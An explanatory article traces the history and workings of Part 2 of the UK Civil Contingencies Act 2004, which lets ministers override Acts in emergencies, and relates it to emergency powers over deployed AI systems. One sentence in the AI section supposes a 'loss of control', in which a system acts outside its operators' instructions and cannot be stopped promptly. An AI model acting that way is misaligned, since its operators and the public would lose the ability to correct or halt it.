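# Emergency powers to override Acts of Parliament, and what they imply for emergency powers over deployed AI systems

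## Acts of Parliament, emergency regulations and control over deployed AI

An emergency power is legal authority for a government to act temporarily in ways that ordinary law forbids or allows only after a long procedure. The broadest such power in British law is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary rules in an emergency that set aside or alter almost any Act of Parliament. Members of both Houses objected to this when the government proposed it. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States are debating who should have a related power, and under what conditions they could order companies to limit, change, suspend or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people already rely on.

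The objections of 2004 rest on a distinction between two kinds of British law, and on what the courts can do about each.

### Acts and regulations

Primary legislation means Acts of Parliament. An Act starts as a bill, which members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords can debate in detail and amend before they pass it and the monarch formally approves it. Secondary legislation means rules that ministers, or occasionally other bodies, make under a power that an Act gives them. These rules include regulations and orders, and most are issued as documents called statutory instruments.

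Secondary legislation makes up most of the country's general public law, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. This is because Parliament has neither the time nor the capacity to write every technical detail into Acts. But Parliament has little control over it. Members can approve or reject a statutory instrument but, with very few exceptions, cannot amend it. They rarely reject one, having done so 16 times between 1950 and June 2022, and the Commons has not done so since 1979.

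Courts have stronger control, but only over secondary legislation. Lord Neuberger, then president of the UK Supreme Court, explained why in *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016). A court cannot refuse to apply an Act, apart from "arguable extreme exceptions" that he hoped no one would ever test. But it can declare a regulation invalid if the minister who made it went beyond the power Parliament gave, even if both Houses voted for the regulation. Neuberger reasoned that this upholds Parliament's supremacy because it holds the minister to the terms of the Act.

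Lawyers call this kind of examination judicial review. The court decides whether a public authority acted within its legal powers, not whether it acted wisely. If the authority exceeded those powers, the court can quash the regulation, which then has no legal effect.

Judges who object to an Act have no such remedy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Parliament passed an Act that allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. As Mazarelo recounts in *Emergency Legislation in the United Kingdom* (2010), the House of Lords, then the highest court, declared the detention provisions incompatible with human rights law. The declaration did not cancel the provisions, and Parliament replaced them in 2005 with "control orders" that restricted suspects' movements and communications.

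### Henry VIII powers

Most regulations fill in the details of an Act, but a Henry VIII power lets ministers use regulations to change an Act itself. According to UK Parliament's glossary entry *Henry VIII clauses*, the name refers to the king's supposed preference for making law by proclamation rather than through Parliament.

Depending on its wording, such a power may let a minister disapply, modify or repeal a law. Suppose an Act allows large shops to open for only six hours on a Sunday. If a minister disapplies that rule for the six weeks of a sporting event, the shops can open for as long as they like during those weeks, and the limit then applies again without any change to the Act's text. A minister who modifies the rule might raise the limit to eight hours. A minister who repeals the rule removes it from the law, and Parliament would have to pass it again to restore it.

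Many Henry VIII powers are harmless. The Hansard Society points out that ministers need one even to update a name in an old Act, and argues that the concern is what a minister may use the power to do. Two court cases help show which uses are a problem.

The first is the UK Supreme Court case in which Neuberger gave his explanation. A 2012 Act listed the civil legal services that the state would pay for, and let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, "vary or omit services" on the list. In 2013 he proposed using this power to deny legal aid, with some exceptions, to people who were not lawfully resident in the country or had never lived there lawfully for 12 months. The Court held that he could not, because his draft order excluded a group of people and the Act only let him change which services were covered.

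The other case concerned protest. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police may impose conditions on a march that they reasonably believe may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". A 2022 Act let the Home Secretary make regulations about what that phrase means. The government first tried to lower this threshold through a bill, but the House of Lords voted the change down. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025), the government then made regulations to substantially the same effect, and this time both Houses approved them. From June 2023, a hindrance to daily activities that was "more than minor" could count as serious disruption. The campaign group Liberty challenged the regulations, and the High Court quashed them in May 2024. The Court of Appeal agreed a year later. It reasoned that "serious"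 sets a relatively high threshold and "more than minor" a relatively low one, so the Home Secretary had gone beyond her power to define the test and had changed it.

In both cases the judges drew on the principle that Parliament only exceptionally gives ministers a power to modify Acts, so a court should read such a power restrictively where its scope is in doubt. The UK Supreme Court also said that where the wording leaves little room for doubt, judges may not narrow the power by an artificial reading. A court would therefore seem unlikely to restrict a minister's use of a very broad, plainly worded power. But the same judgment quotes a textbook on legislation, which says that the more general the words, the more likely it is that a particular use of them falls outside anything Parliament had in mind. The 2004 Act confers its power in very general words, so it matters a good deal which of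 these two propositions a court would apply.

### The Emergency Powers Act 1920 and its replacement

The 2004 Act replaced the much shorter Emergency Powers Act, which Parliament passed in October 1920 after the emergency laws of the First World War had lapsed. The 1920 Act was aimed at strikes. Baroness Scotland, the Home Office minister who introduced the 2004 bill in the Lords, recalled that the police strike of 1919 was still fresh in the minds of ministers and members at the time (Hansard, 2004). Mazarelo, drawing on the legal scholar Clive Walker, notes that a major miners' strike was narrowly averted in the week the 1920 bill passed.

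Under the Act, the monarch could proclaim a state of emergency on ministers' advice, and the government could then make regulations to deal with it. A proclamation required actual or imminent interference with transport or with supplies of food, water, fuel or light, serious enough to deprive a substantial part of the community of "the essentials of life". In the original text, reproduced in Statewatch's *Emergency Powers Acts 1920 and 1964 and Civil Protection in Peacetime Act* (2012), the cause had to be an "action" by some person or group. Parliament widened this in 1964, so The Gazette's *A Proclamation* (1973) refers to "events", which could include a flood as well as a strike.

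Governments proclaimed an emergency under the Act twelve times, always because of industrial disputes. A prime minister's answer in Hansard's *Emergency Powers* lists the seven proclaimed after 1954. The first two were over a rail strike in 1955 and a seamen's strike in 1966. The other five came between July 1970 and November 1973 and involved dockers, electricity workers and coal miners. One of those five lasted five days. The last ran for almost four months, from 13 November 1973 to 11 March 1974, and no government used the Act again.

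Mazarelo reports Walker's explanation that other laws had made the Act marginal. Parliament had passed more specific statutes on fuel and energy, strikes and terrorism, and had also reformed trade union law and privatised state-owned industries. The crises of 2000 and 2001 fit that account. When protesters blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, ministers obtained an order under the Energy Act 1976. A minister told the Commons that the order took effect on 11 September, the day it was made, and went before Parliament the next day (Hansard, 2000). It would last a year if both Houses approved it and would otherwise lapse on 19 November. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government restricted the movement of farm animals under the Animal Health Act 1981.

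After the floods, the deputy prime minister promised a review of emergency planning, and that review led to the 2004 bill. Baroness Scotland told the Lords that it would be wrong to see the bill as a response to September 11, and the review had indeed been promised earlier, in November 2000. But according to Hansard, she also said that the review had concentrated on local planning, and that the bill was about "generic capacity rather than any urgent operational need". Local planning is the subject of Part 1 of the Act. The recent crises were weaker grounds for the emergency powers in Part 2, because ministers had handled all of them under other laws.

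The 2004 Act lets the monarch or a senior minister make emergency regulations. The cabinet has no such power in law, although people sometimes say the Act lets it override Parliament. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), the monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal instrument that the monarch approves on the advice of ministers, in this case chiefly the Home Secretary. If arranging such an order would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Commissioners of the Treasury) can make the regulations alone. According to the notes, the Home Secretary is expected to act "by collective agreement" with colleagues, but the notes are not part of the Act.

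### How an AI model reaches its users

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The company that trains the model, its developer, sets these numbers by having computers adjust them repeatedly using huge quantities of text and other data. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and sends it a request. A deployed AI system is a model that people or organisations are already using, through an online service or on their own machines.

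A hospital might use an AI tool to draft discharge letters. A doctor types notes, the hospital's software sends them to a data centre where a copy of the model is running, and the model returns a draft. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. It can switch the tool off or limit it to a few wards, and have doctors write the letters themselves. The host is the company whose computers run the model. It can cut off one customer or stop running the model for everyone, but it often has no say over how the model behaves. The developer mostly controls that, and can retrain the model, add filters, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model from the market.

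One company may fill all of these roles, as when a developer offers its own chatbot from its own data centres. Or the companies may be in different countries, so that a British minister can easily give orders to the hospital but not to the host or the developer. An order for the hospital to stop ends one use of the model, but an order for the developer to stop may also end thousands of unrelated uses in banks, schools and other hospitals, most of which were doing no harm.

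Much of this control disappears with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can download them, run a copy and alter it, including by removing safeguards. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, while the largest need several expensive servers. The developer can take the file off its own website but cannot recall copies already downloaded. To stop the model everywhere, an authority would have to find each host separately, including private individuals.

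An emergency override power over AI would let a government suspend a system for a time, have it changed, or remove it for good, choices a little like those it has over an Act. A government might want this power if attackers were using a model to disable a payment network, or if there were a loss of control, meaning that a system was acting outside its operators' instructions and they could not promptly stop it. The same power could also cut millions of people off from a service they depend on, or be used to shut down one that ministers dislike. In Britain a court could review such an order, but largely against any limits Parliament had put in the Act granting the power. Parliament would therefore need to decide what counts as an emergency, which systems and companies an order may reach, how soon it lapses, and who can cancel it.

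## What Parliament objected to in 2003 and 2004

In June 2003 the government published a draft Civil Contingencies Bill for consultation. Critics concentrated on two provisions. One allowed emergency regulations to "disapply or modify" any enactment, a term that covers Acts of Parliament as well as the rules made under them. The other required courts to treat emergency regulations as an Act when someone challenged them on human rights grounds.

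This human rights clause would have taken away a court's main remedy, which was to quash emergency regulations that breached a right in the Human Rights Act 1998, such as the right to liberty. A court could still have declared the breach. So someone ministers had confined to a quarantine zone under emergency regulations could have won a human rights case and still have had to stay there.

Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister in charge of the bill, later told MPs that the government had included the clause to prompt discussion, and that its consultation paper had said the case for it was "by no means certain". Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that it had also prompted "horrified responses". The exchange is in *Clause 29* (2004), a transcript on TheyWorkForYou, a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

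### The Joint Committee's list

The Joint Committee on the Draft Civil Contingencies Bill, made up of MPs and peers, reported on the draft in late 2003. According to Baroness Buscombe, who led for the Conservative opposition in the Lords, it recommended that the bill name 21 Acts that emergency regulations could not affect (Hansard, *Civil Contingencies Bill*). It also found the definition of an emergency too general. Baroness Scotland, the Home Office minister, recalled that the committee had asked for a requirement of "serious" damage (Hansard, 2004). The committee also raised the idea of an expiry date for the emergency powers, which the Lords took up a year later.

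Liberty and Justice, two groups that campaign on civil liberties and law reform, attacked the human rights clause during the consultation. They and the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, also commented on the power to change Acts. Opposition MPs drew on all three organisations when they wrote their amendments.

The government made substantial concessions. It dropped the human rights clause, added the word "serious", and removed a provision on protecting "political, administrative or economic stability". Fiona Mactaggart, a junior Home Office minister, explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2004) that a threat to stability was not in itself the sort of emergency in which ministers should use such powers.

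But the government rejected the list of constitutional Acts. It told the committee in its written reply that it knew of no legislation that had ever defined which Acts were constitutional. It also doubted that they could be separated from the rest, because Parliament tends to put important and minor provisions into the same Act. It added that it could not "presently envisage circumstances" in which the power would lawfully allow a substantive change to a constitutional Act. However, it thought Parliament might be content with trivial changes, and that remark caused it trouble for the rest of the year.

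### In the Commons

The bill reached a Commons committee in early 2004, where Mactaggart acknowledged that it "short-circuits to some degree the usual democratic process". On 10 February the committee debated three Conservative amendments on the power over Acts, which TheyWorkForYou reproduces. Amendment 86 would have removed the power. Amendment 82 would have kept it but exempted the Human Rights Act. Amendment 87 would have exempted both that Act and "any past legislation which makes up the statutory framework of the British Constitution".

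Ministers had a fair complaint about amendment 87, because nobody could have said with confidence what those last words covered. The complaint did not apply to a rival Liberal Democrat proposal, which listed the protected laws by name. The list ran from Magna Carta to the House of Lords Act 1999 and included the Acts that set up the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Allan and his Conservative allies said ministers could ask Parliament to remove any entry they disliked. On the lack of a precedent, Allan remarked that "precedents have to start somewhere".

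Oliver Heald, who moved the Conservative amendments, thought ministers were being inconsistent. They wanted a wide power because nobody could foresee the next emergency, but asked MPs to accept an assurance about how later ministers would use it. He suggested they follow the approach taken in the rest of the bill, "if in doubt, put it in".

Mactaggart replied that everyone in the room agreed that emergency regulations should not be able to make substantive changes that undermined the constitution. A government that needed to suspend a devolved parliament or defer an election should introduce a separate bill. She thought the courts would already insist on this. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws had suggested that some Acts have a special constitutional status. The government concluded that judges would expect clear words before accepting that ministers could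 rewrite such an Act, and the bill contained no such words.

When Heald asked what a trivial change would be, Mactaggart gave the example of the European Communities Act 1972, under which ministers needed an Order in Council to put European law into effect. If an emergency made such an order impossible, regulations might provide another procedure. Heald did not find this trivial, because the procedure for making a law is often the safeguard against a bad one. He seems to have been right, since a change that looks technical to the minister who makes it may remove the step at which someone else could have objected.

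It is unclear how much legal weight Mactaggart's assurance carried. Since the House of Lords decided *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, courts have been able to consult what ministers told Parliament about a bill, but generally only where the Act's wording is ambiguous or obscure. The phrase "disapply or modify an enactment" is clear on its face, so a judge might never have considered her speech.

Heald and Allan withdrew their amendments without a vote and promised to return to them.

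The critics won their clearest success in the Commons the same afternoon. Officials had discovered that dropping the human rights clause was not enough, because the Human Rights Act itself treats some regulations as primary legislation, particularly those that amend an Act. Critics most feared regulations that amended Acts, and these would have kept the protection that the government said it had given up. Alexander's amendment 114 provided that emergency regulations would count as secondary legislation for human rights purposes "whether or not they amend primary legislation", so that a court could quash them. The committee accepted the amendment without a vote.

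The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks bills for their effect on rights, still worried that emergency regulations might relieve public authorities of their duty under section 6 of the Human Rights Act. That section requires authorities such as the police and local councils to respect the rights the Act protects. The government responded with amendment 93, which required ministers to state in the regulations that they were satisfied the rules were compatible with those rights. This was a weak safeguard because it relied on the judgment of the person making the regulations.

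### Asking Parliament first

The full House of Commons returned to the bill on 24 May 2004 and considered amendment 4, which addressed the main point in dispute. The amendment would have required both Houses to approve in advance any emergency regulations that disapplied or modified an Act. Ministers could still have made most emergency regulations at once.

MPs barely discussed it. The government had set a fixed timetable, and Hansard shows that debate on the emergency powers ended at nine o'clock with Mactaggart in mid-sentence. The only vote on this group of proposals was on new clause 3, which would have sent draft regulations to a small cross-party committee of Privy Counsellors, senior politicians whom the government can brief confidentially. It failed by 136 votes to 278. The House never voted separately on amendment 4. Heald complained that six new clauses, one new schedule and 87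 amendments had gone without debate.

Ministers objected that the committee of Privy Counsellors would cause delay, and that objection applies more strongly to amendment 4. A few senior politicians can talk by telephone, but both Houses of Parliament have to assemble, which an attack or an epidemic might prevent. An earlier version of the committee proposal had let ministers skip the committee in urgent cases, while amendment 4 had no such exception. However, Alexander had pointed out in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004) that a government with bad intentions could always claim urgency, so an exception might have defeated the purpose.

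In November, Lord Phillips of Sudbury, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a lighter version in the Lords. The prime minister would appoint a panel of up to twelve Privy Counsellors, and at least four would have to agree that the conditions for using the powers existed. Lord Elton, a Conservative and former Home Office minister, liked the idea but said that letting the prime minister choose the panel was "like giving the key to the burglar". He suggested High Court judges instead. Baroness Scotland replied that other judges might later have to review their colleagues' decision. Buscombe, the bill's most persistent critic, would not support the panel either, arguing that a minister facing something like the September 11 attacks should not have to search for Privy Counsellors in the middle of the night.

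MPs also asked for longer than the usual 90-minute limit to debate regulations once ministers had made them. Alexander agreed that 90 minutes was unlikely to be enough, but he would not change the limit and said the government would find extra time when needed.

### The Lords and a power "of any kind"

In the Lords on 21 October, Lord Archer of Sandwell, a senior lawyer on the government's own benches, drew attention to the bill's statement that emergency regulations could "make provision of any kind that could be made by Act of Parliament". A long list followed, including evacuation and the seizure of property, but it began "in particular", so its items were only examples. If emergencies were too unpredictable for a full list, he asked, "why make half a list"? Archer thought the bill set conditions for invoking the power but put almost no limits on what ministers could then do with it.

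The Earl of Onslow, a Conservative, said that no ruler of England had ever held such powers: "No emergency allows the concept of unfettered autocracy like this." Lord Lucas, another Conservative, who had sat on the Joint Committee, said that Parliament was handing its entire power to the executive and asking only to be involved some days later.

According to Hansard, Lord Bassam of Brighton replied for the government that emergencies were by nature unpredictable, so a list of permitted measures that tried to cover every case would be unworkable and might put the country at risk. He said the power was limited because every regulation would have to be necessary, proportionate and compatible with human rights, and Parliament would examine it. He added that even a partial list improved on the 1920 Act, which had given no indication of what regulations might contain.

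Onslow and Lucas somewhat overstated the case. A minister who used an outbreak of disease to abolish the House of Lords would have failed Bassam's tests, and a court could have said so. But the tests all concerned the link between a measure and an emergency. None of them protected any particular law, and many measures might look proportionate in a bad enough emergency.

Peers also worried about the test for judging an emergency. The first draft of the bill let ministers make any provision they "thought" would help. Lucas said that a person can think something without asking anyone, but a person who is satisfied of it has made some enquiry. Baroness Scotland insisted that the law already required ministers to think reasonably, but the Lords disagreed. UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Bill* (2004) records that on 9 November they voted by 142 to 127 to remove "a Minister of the Crown thinks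 that" from an earlier part of the bill. They then made similar changes to the emergency powers without a vote. The Act as passed requires the person making the regulations to be "satisfied".

Lucas had less success in changing the definition of an emergency, which covered any event that "threatens serious damage". He said that if he held up an orange in Trafalgar Square and called it a nuclear bomb, he would be threatening serious damage. He wanted the threat itself to be serious. Bassam answered that this would cover a very real threat of minor damage, and Baroness Scotland wanted ministers to be able to act on a doubtful report of a nuclear device. Viscount Goschen, another Conservative, proposed requiring both a serious threat and serious damage. That seems the best suggestion, but the House did not adopt it. As a result, little except the general duty to act reasonably stops a minister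 from using the powers against a very unlikely disaster.

The government made two more concessions on 9 November. One required whoever makes emergency regulations to have regard to the importance of letting Parliament and the senior courts examine them. Baroness Scotland gave the example of a disease to which members of Parliament had been exposed. Ministers could close the building, but they would have to consider quarantining the members somewhere with video links. Goschen preferred a ban on anything that hindered Parliament or the courts, but Scotland thought such a strict rule could stop ministers from restricting travel and gatherings during an epidemic.

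The other concession was that regulations could not amend the Human Rights Act, as amendment 82 had proposed nine months earlier. Ministers had said all along that this was unnecessary. Baroness Scotland still thought so, but she accepted that civil liberties groups and members of both Houses wanted certainty. The restriction also dealt with the worry about section 6 more firmly than a minister's statement could.

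### The argument over protected laws

By now ministers had two main arguments against protecting anything more. One was that nobody can foresee which laws will get in the way.

The evidence for this is better than the critics allowed, and most of it concerns laws that few people would think of as emergency laws. BT, the telephone company, feared that ministers might order it to send staff into danger, and a Conservative MP proposed protecting the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Mactaggart replied that rescuers might need heavy digging machines and people who can operate them. If ministers requisitioned a company's workers along with its machines, they might have to modify safety law to protect the employer. Baroness Scotland mentioned the rules on lorry drivers' licences and working hours. She also suggested that ministers might want heavier penalties for hoax calls during a fuel shortage,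 when one could waste the last of an ambulance's petrol.

The argument therefore seems a good answer to Goschen's proposal that the bill list the Acts ministers *could* change. He said that American officials had needed quick decisions, rescue teams and fighter aircraft after September 11, and had not needed to repeal anything. In his view, only a tiny fraction of the statute book could ever obstruct a response, and a government that took planning seriously would already have gone through it. But anyone drawing up such a list could easily have missed the rules on lorry drivers' hours, and would have discovered the mistake during the emergency. Allan, who wanted much tighter limits, conceded that ministers could not search every Act for every possible problem.

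The difficulty of predicting which laws will cause trouble in an emergency is a poor argument against a list of Acts that ministers could not change. Protecting the Bill of Rights only requires being fairly sure that this one Act will not cause trouble, and ministers were sure. Baroness Scotland said on 9 November that it was "difficult to think of a plausible scenario" in which emergency regulations would involve the Acts on Buscombe's list. She meant that protecting them was unnecessary, but her statement also implies that protecting them would hardly have restricted ministers.

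Parliament could still have changed a protected Act by passing another Act, and it can do that quickly. Lord Stoddart of Swindon, an independent Labour peer, recalled that the anti-terrorism bill of 2001 had gone through the Commons in three days and the Lords in about eleven. He was criticising hasty legislation, but his example gives a rough idea of the delay that a protected list would have caused.

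In at least one case, absolute protection for an Act might have done more harm. Lucas described a biological attack two weeks before a general election, when Parliament has been dissolved and there are no MPs to pass a bill. The disease spreads by contact, so the election cannot be held. Baroness Scotland believed that the Queen could use emergency regulations to recall the old Parliament, but promised to check. Buscombe's list included section 7 of the Parliament Act 1911, which limited the life of a Parliament to five years. If those five years were nearly over, absolute protection for section 7 might have prevented ministers from recalling the body meant to supervise them. A narrower rule could have avoided this, for example by allowing an extension of a few weeks solely to recall Parliament, but no one proposed such a rule.

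The government's other argument was that listing protected Acts could weaken the constitution. Lawyers presume that when an Act mentions some things of a kind, it leaves out the others on purpose. If the bill protected seven constitutional Acts, Baroness Scotland said, a judge might conclude that ministers were free to change the rest, perhaps by suspending the Scottish Parliament.

This is a more serious point, but the bill already contained exceptions of the same kind. It protected the Human Rights Act and Part 2 of the bill itself, and it barred regulations from imposing military service or banning strikes. When Lord Lester of Herne Hill, a Liberal Democrat and human rights barrister, asked why the bill needed to mention strikes when the Human Rights Act partly covered them, Baroness Scotland called it a "belt-and-braces approach". Lord Donaldson of Lymington, a retired senior judge, asked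 why habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, could not be protected in the same way. She replied that the Human Rights Act was enough. A sentence saying that the list implied nothing about other Acts would probably have removed most of the danger.

The Conservatives were also inconsistent. On 16 November, they asked the Lords to remove the protection for strikes and lost by 138 votes to 200. Just afterwards, they asked the Lords to protect more Acts.

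Their amendment 17 then named seven more laws: the Habeas Corpus Act 1816, section 7 of the Parliament Act, the Bill of Rights, the Act of Settlement 1700 and three Acts on the membership of the two Houses. Goschen called the amendment "drawing a line in the sand". Lester called it a "shopping list" of old statutes, some important and some not, which left out Magna Carta and the Scotland Act. Lester wanted a written constitution instead. Goschen answered that Britain was unlikely to have one before the parliamentary session was due to end that Thursday.

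The Lords rejected the amendment by 169 votes to 146. The division list from UK Parliament includes 37 Liberal Democrats who voted with the government, and the amendment would have passed if they had abstained. Their colleagues in the Commons had proposed a much longer list in February, and only a week before the vote their own spokeswoman, Baroness Falkner, had said that the Parliament Act deserved the same protection as the Human Rights Act. A majority of peers may well have wanted to protect some constitutional laws, but they did not agree on which ones or on whether a list was the right way to do it.

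### An expiry date for the powers

The last dispute was about whether Part 2 should expire. Each set of emergency regulations would lapse after at most 30 days, but the power to make new ones would be permanent. Buscombe first proposed that the power should end after a year. When ministers said this was too short for planning, she changed it to three years, renewable for up to three years at a time if both Houses agreed.

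Baroness Scotland objected that the need for emergency powers would not go away, and that a regular review would have nothing to examine if nobody had used them. Governments had gone 29 years without using the 1920 Act. Lord Avebury, a Liberal Democrat, was partly persuaded. He did not want Parliament to spend time re-enacting a law that was working, and suggested that an independent person report on it, as already happened with terrorism law. He said his party would be inclined to support Buscombe if the government refused, which it did.

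The Lords voted for the first of the expiry amendments by 162 to 126, according to UK Parliament. The Commons rejected the change. On 18 November, with the session about to end, the Lords voted by 152 to 123 to propose a substitute. UK Parliament lists a Conservative and a Liberal Democrat as the tellers who counted the votes in favour. The government argued that the existing 30-day limit was enough of an expiry provision. It also said, according to Hansard, that Parliament already had regular chances to debate emergency planning. The Act became law the same day without an expiry date for Part 2.

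The government's argument addresses only part of the problem, because a 30-day limit ends each use of the power but does not make Parliament reconsider whether the power is too wide. The best time to reconsider might be during the years when nobody uses it, because members would not be under pressure to agree in an emergency.

| What critics asked for | What they got | What the government refused |
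|---|---|---|
| No power to disapply or modify Acts | Nothing | The whole request |
| Courts able to quash regulations that breach human rights | All of it, through amendment 114 | Nothing |
| Protection for the Human Rights Act | All of it, in November 2004 | Nothing in the end |
| Protection for other constitutional Acts | Ministers' assurances in debate | Any list of such Acts (lost by 146 to 169 in the Lords) |
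| Approval by both Houses before regulations disapply an Act | Approval within seven days after ministers present the regulations | Approval in advance (no separate vote) |
| A cross-party committee or panel to check regulations or the case for them | An assurance that ministers would consult other parties | Any formal body (lost by 136 to 278 in the Commons) |
| More than 90 minutes to debate regulations | An assurance of extra time | A change to the rule |
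| A guarantee that Parliament and the courts keep working | A duty to have regard to their ability to examine the regulations | An absolute duty |
| A narrower definition of an emergency | "Serious" damage, and no reference to political or economic stability | A test of how likely the threat is |
| A stricter test than what a minister "thinks" | A requirement to be "satisfied" | A test with no reference to the minister's own judgment |
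| An expiry date for Part 2 | Only the 30-day limit on each set of regulations, already in the bill | Expiry after three years (passed by the Lords, rejected by the Commons) |

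## How the power works in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* consists of sections 19 to 31, in roughly the order a minister would need them. Suppose a chemical leak has contaminated the reservoirs supplying the West Midlands. Water companies can bring in enough drinking water by tanker only if the drivers work longer than the law on drivers' hours allows. The Home Secretary is considering emergency regulations to disapply that law for a few weeks.

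### The definition of an emergency

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

An event counts as threatening human welfare only if it involves, causes or could cause at least one of eight harms. Four are death, illness or injury, homelessness and damage to property. The others are disruption to communications, to transport, to health services, and to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The leak clearly qualifies, since it has cut off drinking water and might make people ill. The list for the environment covers only contamination and harm to plant or animal life. The Act has no list for security, so a minister, and perhaps later a court, would have to decide what counts as damage to it.

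The Act's closed list excludes some events that a government might want to call an emergency, such as a deadlock in Parliament. But the items on the list are broad, and most large accidents damage property, so whether an event qualifies often depends on whether the damage is "serious", a word the Act does not define.

The damage must also be large enough to affect the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or one of nine English regions, though the event that causes it can happen abroad. The Cabinet Office's explanatory notes contrast this threshold with Part 1 of the Act, on local planning, where serious damage in a single "place" is enough. A leak that fouled one village's well might count as an emergency for the county council's planners but not for the Home Secretary.

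A secretary of state can add the disruption of a particular supply, system, facility or service to the human welfare list, or remove it. According to the notes, this allows for a service becoming so essential that its loss would justify emergency powers. Both Houses must approve such a change in advance, which is not required for emergency regulations.

Official and expert descriptions of Part 2 tend to set a higher bar for using the powers than the Act does. *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, describes the Act as intended for a "catastrophic emergency". *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a Cabinet Office consultation paper, calls emergency regulations a last resort. Neither phrase is in Part 2, so a minister who used the powers in a situation short of a catastrophe would depart from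 government policy but not necessarily break the law.

### Who may act, and on what conditions

The King normally makes the regulations, on ministers' advice. The Home Secretary could make them alone only if waiting for an Order in Council would cause "serious delay", meaning a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct the response. If the taps had already been off for two days and officials could arrange the order by that evening, the Home Secretary would find it hard to justify acting alone.

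Under section 21, whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and that the need for them is urgent.

Under the Act, ministers should first look at the laws they already have. If the transport department could relax the limit on drivers' hours under ordinary legislation, the Home Secretary would need a reason to use emergency powers instead. The Act allows several reasons: relying on the existing law might risk serious delay, finding out whether that law applies might take too long, or the existing law "might be insufficiently effective". The last reason is easy to satisfy, because almost any law might turn out to be insufficient.

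Lawyers disagree about how much the provision on existing legislation restricts ministers. The House of Lords Constitution Committee called it a "significant barrier" to using the Act. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, report this view but reject it. They read the provision as a preference for more specific laws where those would work, and argue that the existence of another power does not by itself rule out using the 2004 Act. Their reading seems closer to the Act's text.

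People often speak of the government "declaring" an emergency, as the monarch did under the 1920 Act, but the 2004 Act has no separate declaration. The regulations begin instead with a written statement. It must describe the emergency and declare that the person making the regulations is satisfied of the following:

- the three conditions in section 21 are met;
- the regulations contain only what is appropriate for dealing with the emergency;
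- their effect is in due proportion to it;
- they are compatible with the rights in the Human Rights Act;
- if a minister is acting alone, an Order in Council would have meant serious delay.

The minister does not have to give reasons or publish evidence. The Cabinet Office notes describe the minister's statement as "symbolic", which slightly understates its effect, because the statement commits the minister to specific claims that an opponent could test in court.

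Ministers have long summed up these conditions as a "triple lock", a phrase that is not in the Act. Under the Cabinet Office's current version, there must be an emergency, the provisions must be necessary and urgent, and the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate. In 2003 the government listed the three locks as seriousness, necessity and geographical proportionality. Moosavian and colleagues complain that nobody has explained the locks adequately and that readers have to piece them together from three sections.

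Before making regulations that affect Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, a senior minister must consult the devolved authorities. For example, the Home Secretary would have to consult the Welsh Government before letting tankers collect water in Wales under the relaxed rules. But a minister can skip this step if "he thinks it necessary by reason of urgency", and failing to consult does not make the regulations invalid. The Lords had objected to the word "thinks" in other parts of the bill, but it stayed in this provision.

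### What the regulations may do

The person making emergency regulations may include anything they are satisfied is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. Section 22 lists twelve purposes, but only as examples. Some of these, such as protecting the activities of banks, Parliament and public bodies generally, cover disruption that would not necessarily count as an emergency in itself.

Regulations may do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, and anything the government could do under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without needing an Act. The section lists examples. Ministers may take or destroy property, with or without compensation. They may order people to leave a place or forbid them to enter it, and ban travel, gatherings or "other specified activities". They may also provide for the deployment of the armed forces, create offences and give new powers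 to courts.

The power to "disapply or modify an enactment" is the tenth item on this list. Enactments include Acts of the Scottish Parliament and Northern Ireland legislation as well as Acts passed at Westminster. For the tanker drivers, a single sentence disapplying the limit on hours for anyone delivering drinking water in the West Midlands would be enough.

Regulations can also let a minister, an official or any other named person use discretion and give orders, including spoken ones. The safeguards apply mainly to the regulations, rather than to the orders given under them. For example, Parliament votes on a regulation that lets an official direct tanker companies, but not on the orders the official then gives them. Moosavian and colleagues point out that the proportionality test applies when ministers make the regulations, but no equivalent test applies when somebody uses them. The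 Human Rights Act fills part of this gap because it binds the officials who give the orders, but many bad orders would not breach anyone's human rights.

Some of those orders might come from coordinators. Ministers must appoint one for each English region and each of the other nations that the regulations cover. The coordinators must follow ministers' directions, but they are not servants of the Crown. Section 25 of the Act once required ministers to consult an independent council before setting up a tribunal by emergency regulations. The government abolished the council in 2013, and the requirement no longer applies.

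### The limits in section 23

The person making the regulations must again judge that each provision is appropriate for dealing with the emergency and proportionate to it. The regulations must also name the nations or regions they cover. If only the West Midlands had lost its water supply, relaxing limits on drivers' hours in Cornwall would be hard to defend.

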